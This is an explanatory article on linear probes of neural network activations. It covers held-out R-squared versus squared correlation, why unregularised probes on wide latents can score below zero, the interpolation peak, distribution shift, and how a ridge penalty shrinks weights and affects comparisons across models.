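# Ridge-regularised linear probes and the fair comparison of representations across models

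## What a linear probe measures and how its score is computed

A linear probe is a small regression or classification model that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activations to test whether those activations predict some quantity, such as the part of speech of a word or the length of a sentence. Researchers keep the network's weights frozen while they fit the probe. For each input, the network computes a series of vectors, layer by layer, and the researcher picks one to feed to the probe. That vector is the input's latent representation, or latent for short. Its width, p, is its number of coordinates, and n is the number of labelled samples used to fit the probe.

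For a numerical target the probe is a weighted sum of the latent's coordinates plus a constant:

$$\hat{y} = w^\top h + b$$

Here h is the latent, w holds one weight per coordinate, b is the intercept and ŷ is the prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) gives the same form for classification, plus a function that turns the sum into class probabilities.

Alain and Bengio (2016) gave the method its name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They blocked the probe's training signal from flowing back into the network. Otherwise the network would adapt to the probe's task, and the score would measure the altered network. Language researchers had started a little earlier. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) begins with two 2015 papers, one by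 Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Other groups soon did the same with sentence vectors and the hidden states of translation systems.

Most researchers keep the probe linear because a linear model is too weak to solve a hard task alone. Lee and Kondor (2026) add a geometric reason in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. They prove that if two networks produce identical output scores, then under mild conditions their final-layer latents differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. Any linear readout of one network therefore has an exact counterpart in the other, so the arbitrary choice of coordinates does not affect what a linear probe could in principle recover.

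### Held-out R-squared

The usual score for a numerical target is R-squared on samples that played no part in fitting the probe. If the sums run over those unseen samples and ȳ is the mean of their targets, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

The score is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to that of a baseline that predicts the mean whatever the latent is. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that only matches the baseline scores 0. The score has no lower bound because prediction errors can be arbitrarily large.

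A probe's score on unseen samples can be negative. Suppose four such samples have targets 1, 2, 3 and 4, with mean 2.5, and the probe predicts −1, 4, 1 and 6.

| Target | Prediction | Squared error of the probe | Squared error of predicting 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 4 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2.25 |
| **Sum** | | **16** | **5** |

Held-out R-squared is 1 − 16/5 = −2.2. Predicting 2.5 for all four held-out targets, without using the latents, would have given a squared error of 5, less than a third of the probe's 16.

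The mean in the denominator can come from the test samples, as here, or from the training samples. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample $R^2$*, use the training mean because a baseline used in practice would have only the training data. They show that when the training and test samples come from the same population, the expected squared error of the training mean is (n + 1)/n times the variance of the target, where n is the number of training samples. With 100 training samples, the choice therefore changes the denominator by about one per cent. It matters much more when the two sets come from different populations. The choice cannot change which of two probes scores higher on the same samples, since both scores have the same denominator.

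### Why squared correlation hides the failure

Many papers use the name R-squared for a different number, the squared correlation r² between predictions and targets. The two are equal on the training set for least squares with an intercept, but they can differ on unseen samples. In the four-sample example, the squared correlation is 81/145, or 0.56, which looks respectable even though the probe predicts much worse than a constant.

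Correlation only registers whether predictions rise and fall with the targets. It ignores whether they do so by the right amount and around the right level. Expanding the squared error makes the difference exact:

$$R^2 = r^2 - \left(\frac{s_{\hat{y}}}{s_y} - r\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\bar{\hat{y}} - \bar{y}}{s_y}\right)^2$$

The symbols s are the standard deviations of the predictions and of the targets on the test samples. The middle term is the penalty for a wrong scale, and the last term is the penalty for a wrong offset. In the example, the predictions and targets both average 2.5, so the offset is right. But the predictions spread about 2.4 times as widely as the targets, which puts R-squared 2.76 below r². Adding 1 to every prediction would lower R-squared further, to −3, but leave r² at 0.56.

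Multiplying each prediction's distance from 2.5 by 0.31 would also raise R-squared to 0.56, but calculating that factor requires the test targets. Squared correlation (r²) in effect applies this kind of correction to every probe, as Staerk, Klinkhammer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalizability of polygenic prediction models*, because it equals the R-squared of a new regression fitted on the test data with the old predictions as its only input. The correction can also reverse the sign, so a probe whose predictions fall as the targets rise can still have a high r².

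Staerk and colleagues met this problem when predicting body height from DNA variants, age, sex and ancestry measures. One model, fitted to people of European ancestry, had a squared correlation of 0.566 on people of South Asian ancestry, slightly below its 0.591 on Europeans. But its R-squared on the South Asian group was −0.076 with the test mean as the baseline, because it overestimated almost everyone's height by a similar amount. The same predictions scored 0.173 with the training mean as the baseline. Of the three methods they compared on this group, the one with the lowest squared correlation had the highest R-squared.

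Using squared correlation (r²) to score probes can be justified, because errors of scale are easy to correct and a poorly fitted probe does not remove information from the latent. Staerk and colleagues accept r² where the aim is to rank people by risk, and they recommend reporting it alongside R². However, ignoring errors of scale raises the scores of the worst-fitting probes most. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, derives the gap between the two measures and finds that it is small for ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty but can be wide for overfitted least squares. A table of r² values can therefore make an overfitted, unregularised probe look nearly adequate.

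### Held-out score and population score

Even when computed correctly, a held-out R-squared depends on the number of training samples as well as on the latent. With unlimited training samples, a probe would reach the population R-squared, the share of the target's variance that the best possible linear readout would explain. The weights of a probe fitted to n samples are only estimates of the best weights, and the errors in those estimates add to the probe's prediction error.

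The difference between the two scores can be very large. Tipton simulated data in which the population R-squared was always between 0.1 and 0.9. The held-out R-squared of least squares, averaged within each simulated condition, ranged from 0.89 down to −29, and was lowest when the number of predictors was close to the number of samples. Hawinkel and colleagues therefore define out-of-sample R-squared for a specific combination of prediction method, data distribution and training set size.

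### Training, validation and test samples

A probe's score on its own training samples is almost uninformative when the latent is wide. For least squares with an intercept, this training score is never below zero, and adding a coordinate never lowers it. Once there are about as many weights as samples, the probe can usually reproduce any list of training targets exactly, even random numbers.

Researchers therefore divide the labelled samples into three parts. They fit the probe's weights on the training part. They use the validation part to choose settings that fitting does not determine, for instance by fitting several versions of the probe and keeping the one with the lowest validation error. They use the test part only once, at the end, to compute the score. Validation error cannot replace this score, because the setting that does best among many does so partly by luck on the validation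 samples. Staerk and colleagues split their European group into 159,554 people for training, 80,113 for validation and 79,799 for testing, and their methods used the validation set to determine, for example, when to stop adding to a model.

Few probing studies have that many samples. With less data, researchers often use cross-validation: they divide the samples into folds, hold out each fold in turn and fit the probe on the rest. Tipton analyses the leave-one-out version, in which each fold is a single sample. If researchers also use cross-validation to choose the settings, they must still compute the final score on samples that did not influence the choice.

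### The two objectives

An unregularised probe uses ordinary least squares. Its weights and intercept are the ones that minimise the squared error on the n training samples:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(y_i - b - w^\top h_i\right)^2$$

A ridge probe minimises the same sum plus a charge for large weights:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(y_i - b - w^\top h_i\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p} w_j^2$$

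The penalty strength λ is zero or larger, and at λ = 0 the ridge objective reduces to ordinary least squares. The penalty excludes the intercept, so the probe can still match the mean of the targets. Tipton's version first scales every coordinate to mean zero and variance one; otherwise the penalty on a weight would depend on the units of its coordinate. The value of λ is chosen using the validation samples, because a positive penalty can never improve the fit to the training samples.

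### Capacity and information

A probe can score highly because the latent carries information about the target, or because the probe family has enough capacity to fit the target whatever the latent encodes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) ask whether the representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has just learned the task. They note that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a latent that preserves its input without loss. Their remedy, which later work widely adopted, was to give the same probe a second task with random answers that it could solve only by memorising.

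A linear probe has less capacity than a deep one, but its capacity grows with the number of inputs. Alain and Bengio faced this problem with the early layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, which produce a few million numbers per picture. They warned that a probe with so many inputs might overfit, which would make its readings "entirely meaningless". They therefore reduced the number of inputs before fitting, either by keeping a fixed random subset or by averaging over regions of the image.

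"Information" also needs a qualifier, because it can mean what any readout could recover or only what a linear one could. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a printout of an image file in hexadecimal. The printout holds at least as much information as the photograph, but a person can quickly recognise a lion only from the photograph. Within a network, the information a linear readout could recover can rise from one layer to the next even as the information any readout could recover falls. The latter cannot rise if each layer is computed wholly from the one before it. When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, another image classifier, for the category of the picture, the probe's validation error fell from 0.99 on the raw input to 0.31 at the last block they measured.

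Width is a confounder even in that classic result, since the later blocks of ResNet-50 are also wider. After averaging over image regions, the latents of the later blocks have 2,048 coordinates, compared with 256 in the earliest blocks. But even at a fixed width, across the six blocks whose latents all have 1,024 coordinates, the error drops from 0.77 to 0.51, so depth also makes the category easier to read out linearly.

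Belinkov writes probing performance as a function of the probe, its dataset, the original model and the data that trained it. Researchers have often ignored most of these factors when drawing conclusions. Belinkov's examples include a 2018 paper by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, in which "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Barez and colleagues list this inference among the inappropriate uses of probing. A low score may equally come from a probe family that is too weak or, for a wide latent, from too few samples.

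The ranking of two representations might stay the same across probes even if the scores themselves do not mean much. Belinkov reports that a few studies found similar trends with simple and complex probes, but he calls the evidence somewhat anecdotal, and those studies changed the probe while keeping the representations fixed. A comparison across models can change the probe unintentionally. Suppose one model has latents of width 512 and another has latents of width 4,096, and a least-squares probe is fitted to each on the same 1,000 samples. Both probes are linear, but the first has 513 parameters to estimate and the second has 4,097. If the wider model scores lower, it may carry less linearly readable information about the target, or 1,000 samples may be too few to find the information it carries.

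## Why an unregularised probe on a wide latent can score below zero

Least squares estimates all of a probe's weights from the same noisy samples, so a wider latent means more weights with estimation error. For an idealised latent, the exact formula for expected prediction error gives a negative R-squared even at some sample sizes well above the latent's width.

### The expected error of least squares

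Suppose the target is a weighted sum of the latent's coordinates plus noise with variance σ², where the noise is the part of the target that a linear readout of the latent cannot recover. Suppose also that the coordinates are independent standard normal variables, that the samples are independent, and that the probe needs no intercept. The expected error then follows in four steps.

1. Stack the n training latents as the rows of a matrix H, and the n noise values in a vector ε. The fitted weights differ from the true ones by (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀε. The true weights do not appear in this expression, so the error comes entirely from the noise.
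2. On a new sample, the expected squared error is σ², for that sample's own noise, plus the sum of the squared errors in the weights. Averaged over the training noise, that sum is σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of (HᵀH)⁻¹.
3. Each diagonal entry belongs to one coordinate. It equals 1 divided by the squared length of the part of that coordinate's column in H that the other p − 1 columns cannot reproduce. A column has n entries, so this part has only n − p + 1 dimensions to vary in. For Gaussian coordinates, the average of the reciprocal is 1/(n − p − 1).
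4. There are p coordinates, so the errors in the weights contribute σ²p/(n − p − 1).

Adding the two contributions gives, for n above p + 1:

$$E\left[(y-\hat{y})^2\right] = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}$$

Breiman and Freedman published this result in 1983, and Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, extended it to the case where p exceeds n. Width harms the probe in step 3 because, with 800 samples and 768 coordinates, only 33 of the 800 dimensions remain for estimating each weight.

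Dividing by the variance of the target turns the error into an approximate held-out R-squared:

$$R^2 \approx 1 - \left(1 - R^2_{\text{pop}}\right)\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}$$

Here R²_pop is the population R-squared. The table lists values calculated from the formula, not measured, for latents of width 768, a common width for transformers. Fitting an intercept would lower these values slightly.

| Training samples (n) | Population R² = 0.95 | Population R² = 0.8 | Population R² = 0.5 |
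|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | −0.29 | −4.15 | −11.89 |
| 850 | 0.48 | −1.10 | −4.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.14 | −1.16 |
| 2,000 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

The row for 1,000 samples shows why a probing study can report good scores for some targets and negative scores for others on the same latents. Every probe in that row has the same width and number of samples, so the noise is multiplied by the same factor, about 4.3. This matters little when the noise is 5 per cent of the target's variance, but it pushes the score below zero when the noise is half. A probe can therefore score −1.16 on a latent from which a linear readout could explain half the variance.

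Setting R-squared to zero shows that least squares beats a constant only if n is greater than 1 + p/R²_pop. At width 768, this means more than 961 samples when the population R-squared is 0.8, more than 1,537 when it is 0.5 and more than 7,681 when it is 0.1. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) derive the same condition for large samples, which is that p/n must be below the population R-squared.

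Real latents are not Gaussian, but this can raise the score only slightly, and many distributions give much lower scores than the Gaussian. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proves that the contribution from the weights is at least σ²p/(n − p + 1) for every distribution of the inputs, provided the best readout is linear and the noise has the same variance for every input. With 800 samples and a population R-squared of 0.8, this bound caps the score at about −3.85, compared with −4.15 for Gaussian latents.

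### The interpolation peak and the minimum-norm solution

As n falls towards p, the formula's denominator approaches zero and the expected error grows without limit. Belkin and colleagues show that it is infinite when p is n − 1, n or n + 1. Any single probe still has a finite error, but a few training sets produce errors so large that the average is infinite. This sharp rise is called the interpolation peak because it occurs at about the point where the probe can first interpolate the training data, meaning fit every target exactly.

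*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) explains the peak in test error by the effect of the last sample. Suppose a latent has 768 coordinates and the probe already has 767 samples. Those samples span every direction of the latent space except one. The next sample has a squared length of about 768, but on average only 1 of that lies in the missing direction. To fit the new target exactly, including its noise, the probe has to use this small component, so it needs a large weight in that direction. Test samples vary in that direction as much as in any other, so the large weight produces large errors.

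When p exceeds n, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training targets exactly. Software that uses the pseudoinverse returns the set with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent on the squared error reaches the same solution if it starts from zero weights and runs to convergence, and a ridge probe approaches it as λ shrinks towards zero. The software or the optimiser therefore still biases an "unregularised" probe on a very wide latent towards small weights.

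Hastie and colleagues split the error of the minimum-norm solution into two parts that move in opposite directions as the latent gets wider. One part is lost signal. The weights can only lie in the n directions that the training samples span, so a wider latent leaves more of the true weights out of reach. The other part comes from fitting the noise, and it shrinks with width because the probe can spread the necessary weights over more coordinates and keep each one small. If the coordinates are independent with equal variance, and s² is the variance of the part of the target that is linear in the latent, Belkin and colleagues give the expected error for p of at least n + 2 as

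$$E\left[(y-\hat{y})^2\right] = s^2\left(1-\frac{n}{p}\right) + \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{n}{p-n-1}\right)$$

For width 768 and a population R-squared of 0.8, the formula gives a held-out R-squared of about 0.07 with 100 samples, 0.20 with 400, −0.09 with 600, −1.36 with 700 and −8.04 with 750. Over much of this range, collecting more data makes the probe worse. Even a nearly perfect latent can score below zero. Nakkiran simulated one with 1,000 coordinates and a population R-squared of 0.99, and the test error peaked at 1,000 samples. For that latent, the formula gives an R-squared of 0.80 with 900 samples and −0.11 with 990. Hastie and colleagues show that when the population R-squared is 0.5 or less, the minimum-norm solution never beats predicting a constant, however wide the latent.

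Unregularised probes are therefore unreliable for comparing models. Take three models whose latents all have a population R-squared of 0.8 for some target, and fit an unregularised probe to each on the same 1,000 samples. The two formulas give scores of about 0.59 for a model of width 512, −7.91 for one of width 1,024 and 0.13 for one of width 4,096. The scores differ widely although the three latents predict the target equally well, and the ranking does not follow width, since the middle model scores lowest.

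The score of 0.13 for the widest model depends on the assumption of equal variances, which real latents usually violate. When p exceeds n, the score also depends on how the variance is distributed across directions and which directions predict the target. Hastie and colleagues analyse a case in which a few hidden factors drive both the coordinates and the target, and the error keeps falling as the width grows past n. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, found similar behaviour in real datasets with far more predictors than samples. When the high-variance directions predict the target, the many low-variance directions act like a built-in ridge penalty. A very wide latent can therefore avoid the negative score that a moderately wide one gets.

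Belkin, Hsu and colleagues popularised the peak in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) as part of a curve they called double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the phenomenon back some three decades further, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites papers from 1989 and 1990. Researchers who train large networks seldom see double descent. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), one likely reason is that measures such as early stopping suppress it. Researchers who fit a probe by gradient descent and stop before it converges have likewise regularised it, even if their paper mentions no penalty.

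### What collinearity does and does not do

The coordinates of a latent are often strongly correlated, but if they are Gaussian and n exceeds p, this correlation does not affect the probe's expected error, so it does not explain a negative score. Hastie and colleagues show that in large samples the error depends only on p/n and the noise variance, whatever the covariance of the features, as long as no direction has vanishing variance. Mourtada explains that an invertible linear change of coordinates does not alter which functions a linear probe can express, so least squares makes the same predictions before and after the change. Such a change can turn correlated Gaussian coordinates into independent ones.

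Correlation between coordinates makes their individual weights unstable. If two coordinates have a correlation of 0.99, their difference barely varies in the training set, and the probe may give them weights of 50 and −49 where 0.5 and 0.5 would be right. The difference also barely varies in new samples from the same source, so the large weights have little effect on the predictions. They cause large errors only if the test samples come from a source in which the difference varies more.

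If one coordinate always equals a linear combination of others, HᵀH has no inverse and the least-squares weights are not unique. This is harmless because the minimum-norm solution still exists, and the p in the formula becomes the number of independent directions. Dependence does harm when it holds on the training samples but fails on later ones. Mourtada proves that if latents have a positive probability of falling on some hyperplane (a flat slice of the latent space), no method can guarantee a finite expected error for every possible set of true weights.

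Near-constant coordinates are a practical example. Suppose one unit of a network outputs zero on 99.9 per cent of inputs. In 1,000 training samples, there is a 37 per cent chance that the unit is never active, in which case the minimum-norm solution gives it a weight of zero. There is also a 37 per cent chance that it is active exactly once. The probe then uses the unit's weight to fit that sample perfectly, including its noise, and applies the same weight to every later input that activates the unit. A sample that so strongly influences its own prediction has high leverage, and Mourtada shows that the expected error rises when leverage is uneven across samples.

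Finite precision can also make collinearity matter. Single-precision numbers have about seven significant digits. If one direction of the latent varies 10,000 times less than another, forming HᵀH squares that ratio to 100 million. Rounding error can then exceed the smaller direction's contribution, and a solver that uses HᵀH may return an almost arbitrary weight for that direction. Solvers that use H directly avoid the squaring, and many discard directions below some cut-off. Two libraries can therefore report different scores for the same unregularised probe.

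### Frames from one episode

The formula assumes independent samples, but researchers often take many latents from one episode, a continuous run of a simulator, game or robot. Consecutive frames look alike, so their latents are nearly the same and each new frame adds little information. If every frame appeared twice with the same latent and target, a dataset of 2,000 frames would hold only 1,000 distinct samples. For width 768 and a population R-squared of 0.8, the expected score would then be 0.14 instead of 0.68. Real frames fall somewhere between exact copies and independent draws.

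Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) derive the error of ridge regression on correlated samples in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*. They find that formulas for independent samples don't predict this error well even when the correlation is fairly mild. In one simulation, the correlation between two samples decayed exponentially with the time between them. The standard estimates of test error were accurate when the correlation faded within a small fraction of a time step, but when it lasted for about 100 steps, some earlier estimates were too high and others too low.

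Correlation also makes the problem harder to see. If researchers split frames at random, most test frames have a close neighbour in the training set, and a probe can predict them well by fitting the neighbour. Atanasov and colleagues show for time series that testing close in time to the training data underestimates the error further away. A probe can therefore get a respectable score under a random split and a negative one on new episodes.

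### Overfitting and distribution shift

All the failures described so far come from badly estimated weights, and more independent samples would fix them. Well-estimated weights can also give a negative score if the relation between latent and target is different in the test samples, which is called distribution shift. For example, Staerk and colleagues' predictions of body height for people of South Asian ancestry were almost all too high.

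In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used ridge probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from vectors for their names. The vectors included activations from two language models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B, and static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words it appears with. He tuned the ridge penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation on the training rows. Under random splits, R-squared was between 0.48 and 0.89. He then held out each of five continents in turn, fitted the probe on the other four and pooled the predictions for all five.

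| Vectors | Random split (latitude / longitude) | Continent held out (latitude / longitude) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | −0.52 / −0.89 |
| Word2Vec word vectors | 0.56 / 0.60 | −0.40 / −0.94 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.75 / 0.79 | −0.31 / −0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.89 | −0.22 / −0.64 |

Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which keep places that share a name separate, scored −0.03 and −0.68. Every kind of vector therefore did worse than a constant prediction on both coordinates, with scores from −0.94 to −0.03.

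Overfitting to too few samples cannot explain these scores. Even with the largest continent held out, more than 22,000 places remained for training, and the widest latents had 4,096 coordinates. At those sizes, least squares multiplies the noise by only about 1.2, even without the penalty. The probes also did well on unseen places when the split was random.

The probes failed to extrapolate. When Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that the place's country could predict linearly, the probes' R-squared fell to 0.01 or less. The probes had mostly learned where each country lies, which does not help locate countries on a continent missing from the training set. For places in the Americas, the Llama-2 probe's median longitude error was 152.5 degrees, compared with 8 degrees under random splits.

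A probe can still score above zero when groups are held out. Barenholtz also predicted the year of death of historical figures, holding out one of five periods at a time. The word vectors scored −0.11 and −0.16, but Pythia scored 0.11 and Llama-2 scored 0.19. The three middle periods had training data on both sides, so the probe had to predict dates outside its training range only for the earliest and latest periods.

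### Finding the cause of a negative score

Three checks help tell the main causes apart: the score on the training samples, how the score changes with a ridge penalty, and how it differs between a random split and one that keeps whole groups together. The table shows the usual pattern for each cause.

| Cause | Training score | Random split | Whole groups held out | Response to a tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
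| Too few samples for the width | Far above the held-out score | Negative | Negative | Large improvement |
| Near-duplicate samples hide a shortage | High | Positive but inflated | Much lower, often negative | Improvement on held-out groups |
| Test groups differ from training groups | Close to the random-split score | Positive | Negative | Little improvement |

The quickest way to check a negative score is to compare it with the training score. Under the Gaussian model, a least-squares probe of width 768 with 1,000 samples and a population R-squared of 0.8 scores about 0.95 on its training samples and 0.14 on new ones. With 10,000 samples the two scores are about 0.82 and 0.78, so overfitting does not explain a negative score at that sample size. Least squares with an intercept never produces a negative training score, so a negative one indicates an error in the code.

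If the weights are badly estimated, adding a ridge penalty should raise the score a great deal. Hastie and colleagues show that the best penalty removes the peak in test error. But a strong enough penalty shrinks every prediction to the training mean, so on a random split it can raise any probe's score from −4 to about zero. Only a score clearly above zero is evidence that the latent carries linearly readable information about the target. Adding a penalty can also fail to reveal a shortage of samples. In the data that Kobak and colleagues studied, which had far fewer samples than predictors, a penalty sometimes brought no improvement over the minimum-norm solution.

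Tuning the penalty on samples from the training groups helps little under distribution shift, because probes with small penalties predict those groups best. Barenholtz's probes had tuned penalties and still failed on new continents.

For the grouped split, researchers should pool the predictions from all held-out groups before computing R-squared, as Barenholtz did. Within one group, the targets may vary so little that the small denominator in R-squared gives even a good probe a low score. If a probe's typical error is 10 units, its R-squared is 0.96 on a dataset whose targets have a standard deviation of 50, but −3 within a group where the standard deviation is 5.

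A gap between the random and the grouped split may arise because the new groups differ systematically from the old ones, or because the training set contains too few groups. Refitting the probe with more training groups can help distinguish these explanations. If the groups are episodes from the same simulator, the score on unseen episodes should rise as training episodes are added, because each is another draw from the same source. With continents there is little room to add groups, since Barenholtz's probes already trained on four of the five.

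## What the ridge penalty does to a probe

A ridge penalty shrinks a probe's weights most in the directions where the training samples vary least, which is where least squares estimates the weights worst. This lowers the expected error, but it also removes most of any signal in those directions.

### Shrinkage in each direction

Subtract the training means from the latents and the targets, so that the intercept drops out. The singular value decomposition then writes the matrix of training latents as

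$$H = \sum_j s_j\, u_j v_j^\top$$

The v_j are perpendicular unit vectors and are the principal components of the training latents. Each u_j has one entry per sample, which gives that sample's relative position along v_j. The singular value s_j measures how widely the samples spread along v_j, and s_j² is n times their variance in that direction.

Setting the derivative of the ridge objective to zero gives the weights (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy. Substituting the decomposition separates them by direction:

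$$\hat{w}_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2+\lambda}\cdot\frac{u_j^\top y}{s_j}\; v_j$$

The second fraction is the least-squares weight in direction j. The penalty multiplies it by the first fraction, the shrinkage factor. This factor is close to 1 where s_j² is much larger than λ, one half where the two are equal, and close to 0 where s_j² is much smaller.

The sum of the shrinkage factors is the probe's effective degrees of freedom:

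$$\mathrm{df}(\lambda) = \sum_j \frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2+\lambda}$$

Without a penalty, this equals the number of directions in which the training samples vary, which is normally p when n exceeds p. It falls towards zero as λ grows. The table gives an example with a latent with three directions, a penalty of 100 and noise of variance 1.

| s_j² | Shrinkage factor | Variance of the least-squares weight | Variance of the ridge weight |
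|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.90 | 0.0011 | 0.0009 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.0000 | 0.0001 |

The probe has three weights but only 1.41 effective degrees of freedom. Almost all the variance of the least-squares weights comes from the weakest direction, where the penalty cuts it by a factor of about 10,000. But the penalty also shrinks the three weights to, on average, 90, 50 and 1 per cent of their true values.

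Gradient descent that starts from zero and stops early produces similar shrinkage. With step size η, the shrinkage factor after t steps is 1 − (1 − ηs_j²)ᵗ, so it fits the strong directions before the weak ones.

### The best penalty when the weights are equally large

The ideal amount of shrinkage depends on the true weight. If direction j has true weight β_j and the probe multiplies its estimate by d, the expected squared error of the weight is

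$$(1-d)^2\beta_j^2 + d^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{s_j^2}$$

The first term is the signal lost to shrinkage, and the second is the remaining effect of the noise, whose variance is σ². The sum is smallest when d = s_j²/(s_j² + σ²/β_j²). This is a ridge factor with a penalty of σ²/β_j², so the best penalty is larger for directions with smaller true weights.

A ridge probe has only one λ for all directions. It is therefore best suited to targets whose true weights are about equally large in every direction, and the Bayesian reading of ridge makes this assumption explicit. Suppose that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and that the noise is also normal. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the posterior probability of the weights is then

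$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left[\sum_i \left(y_i - w^\top h_i\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\sum_j w_j^2\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ², so the ridge weights are the most probable weights. Because the posterior is normal, they are also its mean, so no other estimate has a lower expected squared error if the prior is right.

If the coordinates are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the signal variance is the sum of the squared weights, or about pτ². The best penalty on the summed loss is then

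$$\lambda^* = \frac{p\,\sigma^2}{\sum_j w_j^2} = p\;\frac{1-R^2_{\text{pop}}}{R^2_{\text{pop}}}$$

*On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) credits this formula to a 2020 paper by Nakkiran and colleagues. For width 768 and a population R-squared of 0.8, the formula gives a penalty of 768 × 0.2/0.8 = 192. If the target has variance 1, this penalty corresponds to a prior standard deviation of about 0.03 for each weight.

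The formula does not include the number of samples, n, because the squared errors are summed. If they are averaged instead, as Hastie and colleagues do, the equivalent penalty is λ*/n, or 0.192 with 1,000 samples. A value of λ copied from one paper or software library to another can therefore be wrong by a factor of n.

The difference between the summed and averaged loss also matters when data are plentiful. As samples accumulate, a fixed penalty loses its effect under the summed loss, because s_j² grows in proportion to n, but it continues to shrink the weights under the averaged loss. Kim and Oh (2025) show in *A Ridge Too Far* that the averaged-loss weights converge to the best weights multiplied by μ_j/(μ_j + λ), where μ_j is the population variance in direction j. The probe's R-squared therefore stays below the population R-squared however many samples it has.

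### How much the best penalty gains

For uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance there is a formula for the score of the best ridge probe in large samples. Hastie and colleagues trace the underlying theory to Dicker (2016) and to Dobriban and Wager (2018), who extended it to correlated features. With ρ for the population R-squared, the result simplifies to

$$R^2 \approx \frac{p + n\rho - \sqrt{(p+n\rho)^2 - 4pn\rho^2}}{2p}$$

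The table compares the ridge probe with the unregularised probe at width 768. All values are calculated from the formulas, using the minimum-norm solution when n is below 768.

| Training samples (n) | ρ = 0.8, no penalty | ρ = 0.8, λ = 192 | ρ = 0.5, no penalty | ρ = 0.5, λ = 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.28 | 0.11 |
| 750 | −8.04 | 0.48 | −21.57 | 0.19 |
| 800 | −4.15 | 0.50 | −11.89 | 0.20 |
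| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.56 | −1.16 | 0.23 |
| 2,000 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

With 1,000 samples and a population R-squared of 0.8, the penalty raises the expected score from 0.14 to 0.56. The score is still well below 0.8 because a penalty cannot replace the missing samples. The penalty also removes the interpolation peak, and more data always helps. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) derives a more general result of this kind for ridge probes with the best penalty.

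The spread of the singular values explains the improvement. All 768 directions have the same variance in the population, but in a sample of 1,000 the squared singular values range from about 15 to about 3,520. A penalty of 192 keeps 95 per cent of the weight in the strongest direction and 7 per cent in the weakest. The effective degrees of freedom fall only from 768 to about 541, so most of the improvement comes from shrinking the weights in a minority of badly measured directions.

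In practice the noise and signal variances are unknown, so researchers have to choose λ using held-out data. Some positive penalty is still always better than none, provided that n exceeds p, the best readout is linear, and the noise has mean zero and equal variance for every input. As λ rises slightly from zero, the variance of the weights falls in proportion to λ, while their squared bias grows only in proportion to λ².

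### The score depends on the coordinates

An invertible linear change of coordinates leaves a least-squares score unchanged when there are more samples than features, but it can change a ridge score. Suppose two networks produce identical outputs, but the second stores one direction of its final latent at a hundredth of the scale and multiplies it by 100 in its output layer. Suppose also that this direction has variance 1 in the first network and is uncorrelated with all others, and that the target is the position along it, with no noise. A ridge probe with 1,000 samples and λ = 100 then scores about 0.99 on the first network and about 0.002 on the second.

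Tuning the penalty separately for each network would solve this toy problem because the target has no noise, but it would help less with a noisy target and a wide latent. A penalty small enough to preserve the weak direction would hardly shrink the stronger ones, so the probe would fit noise in those directions almost as freely as least squares does. With limited samples, a ridge probe therefore scores higher on targets encoded in high-variance directions than on equally predictable targets encoded in low-variance ones.

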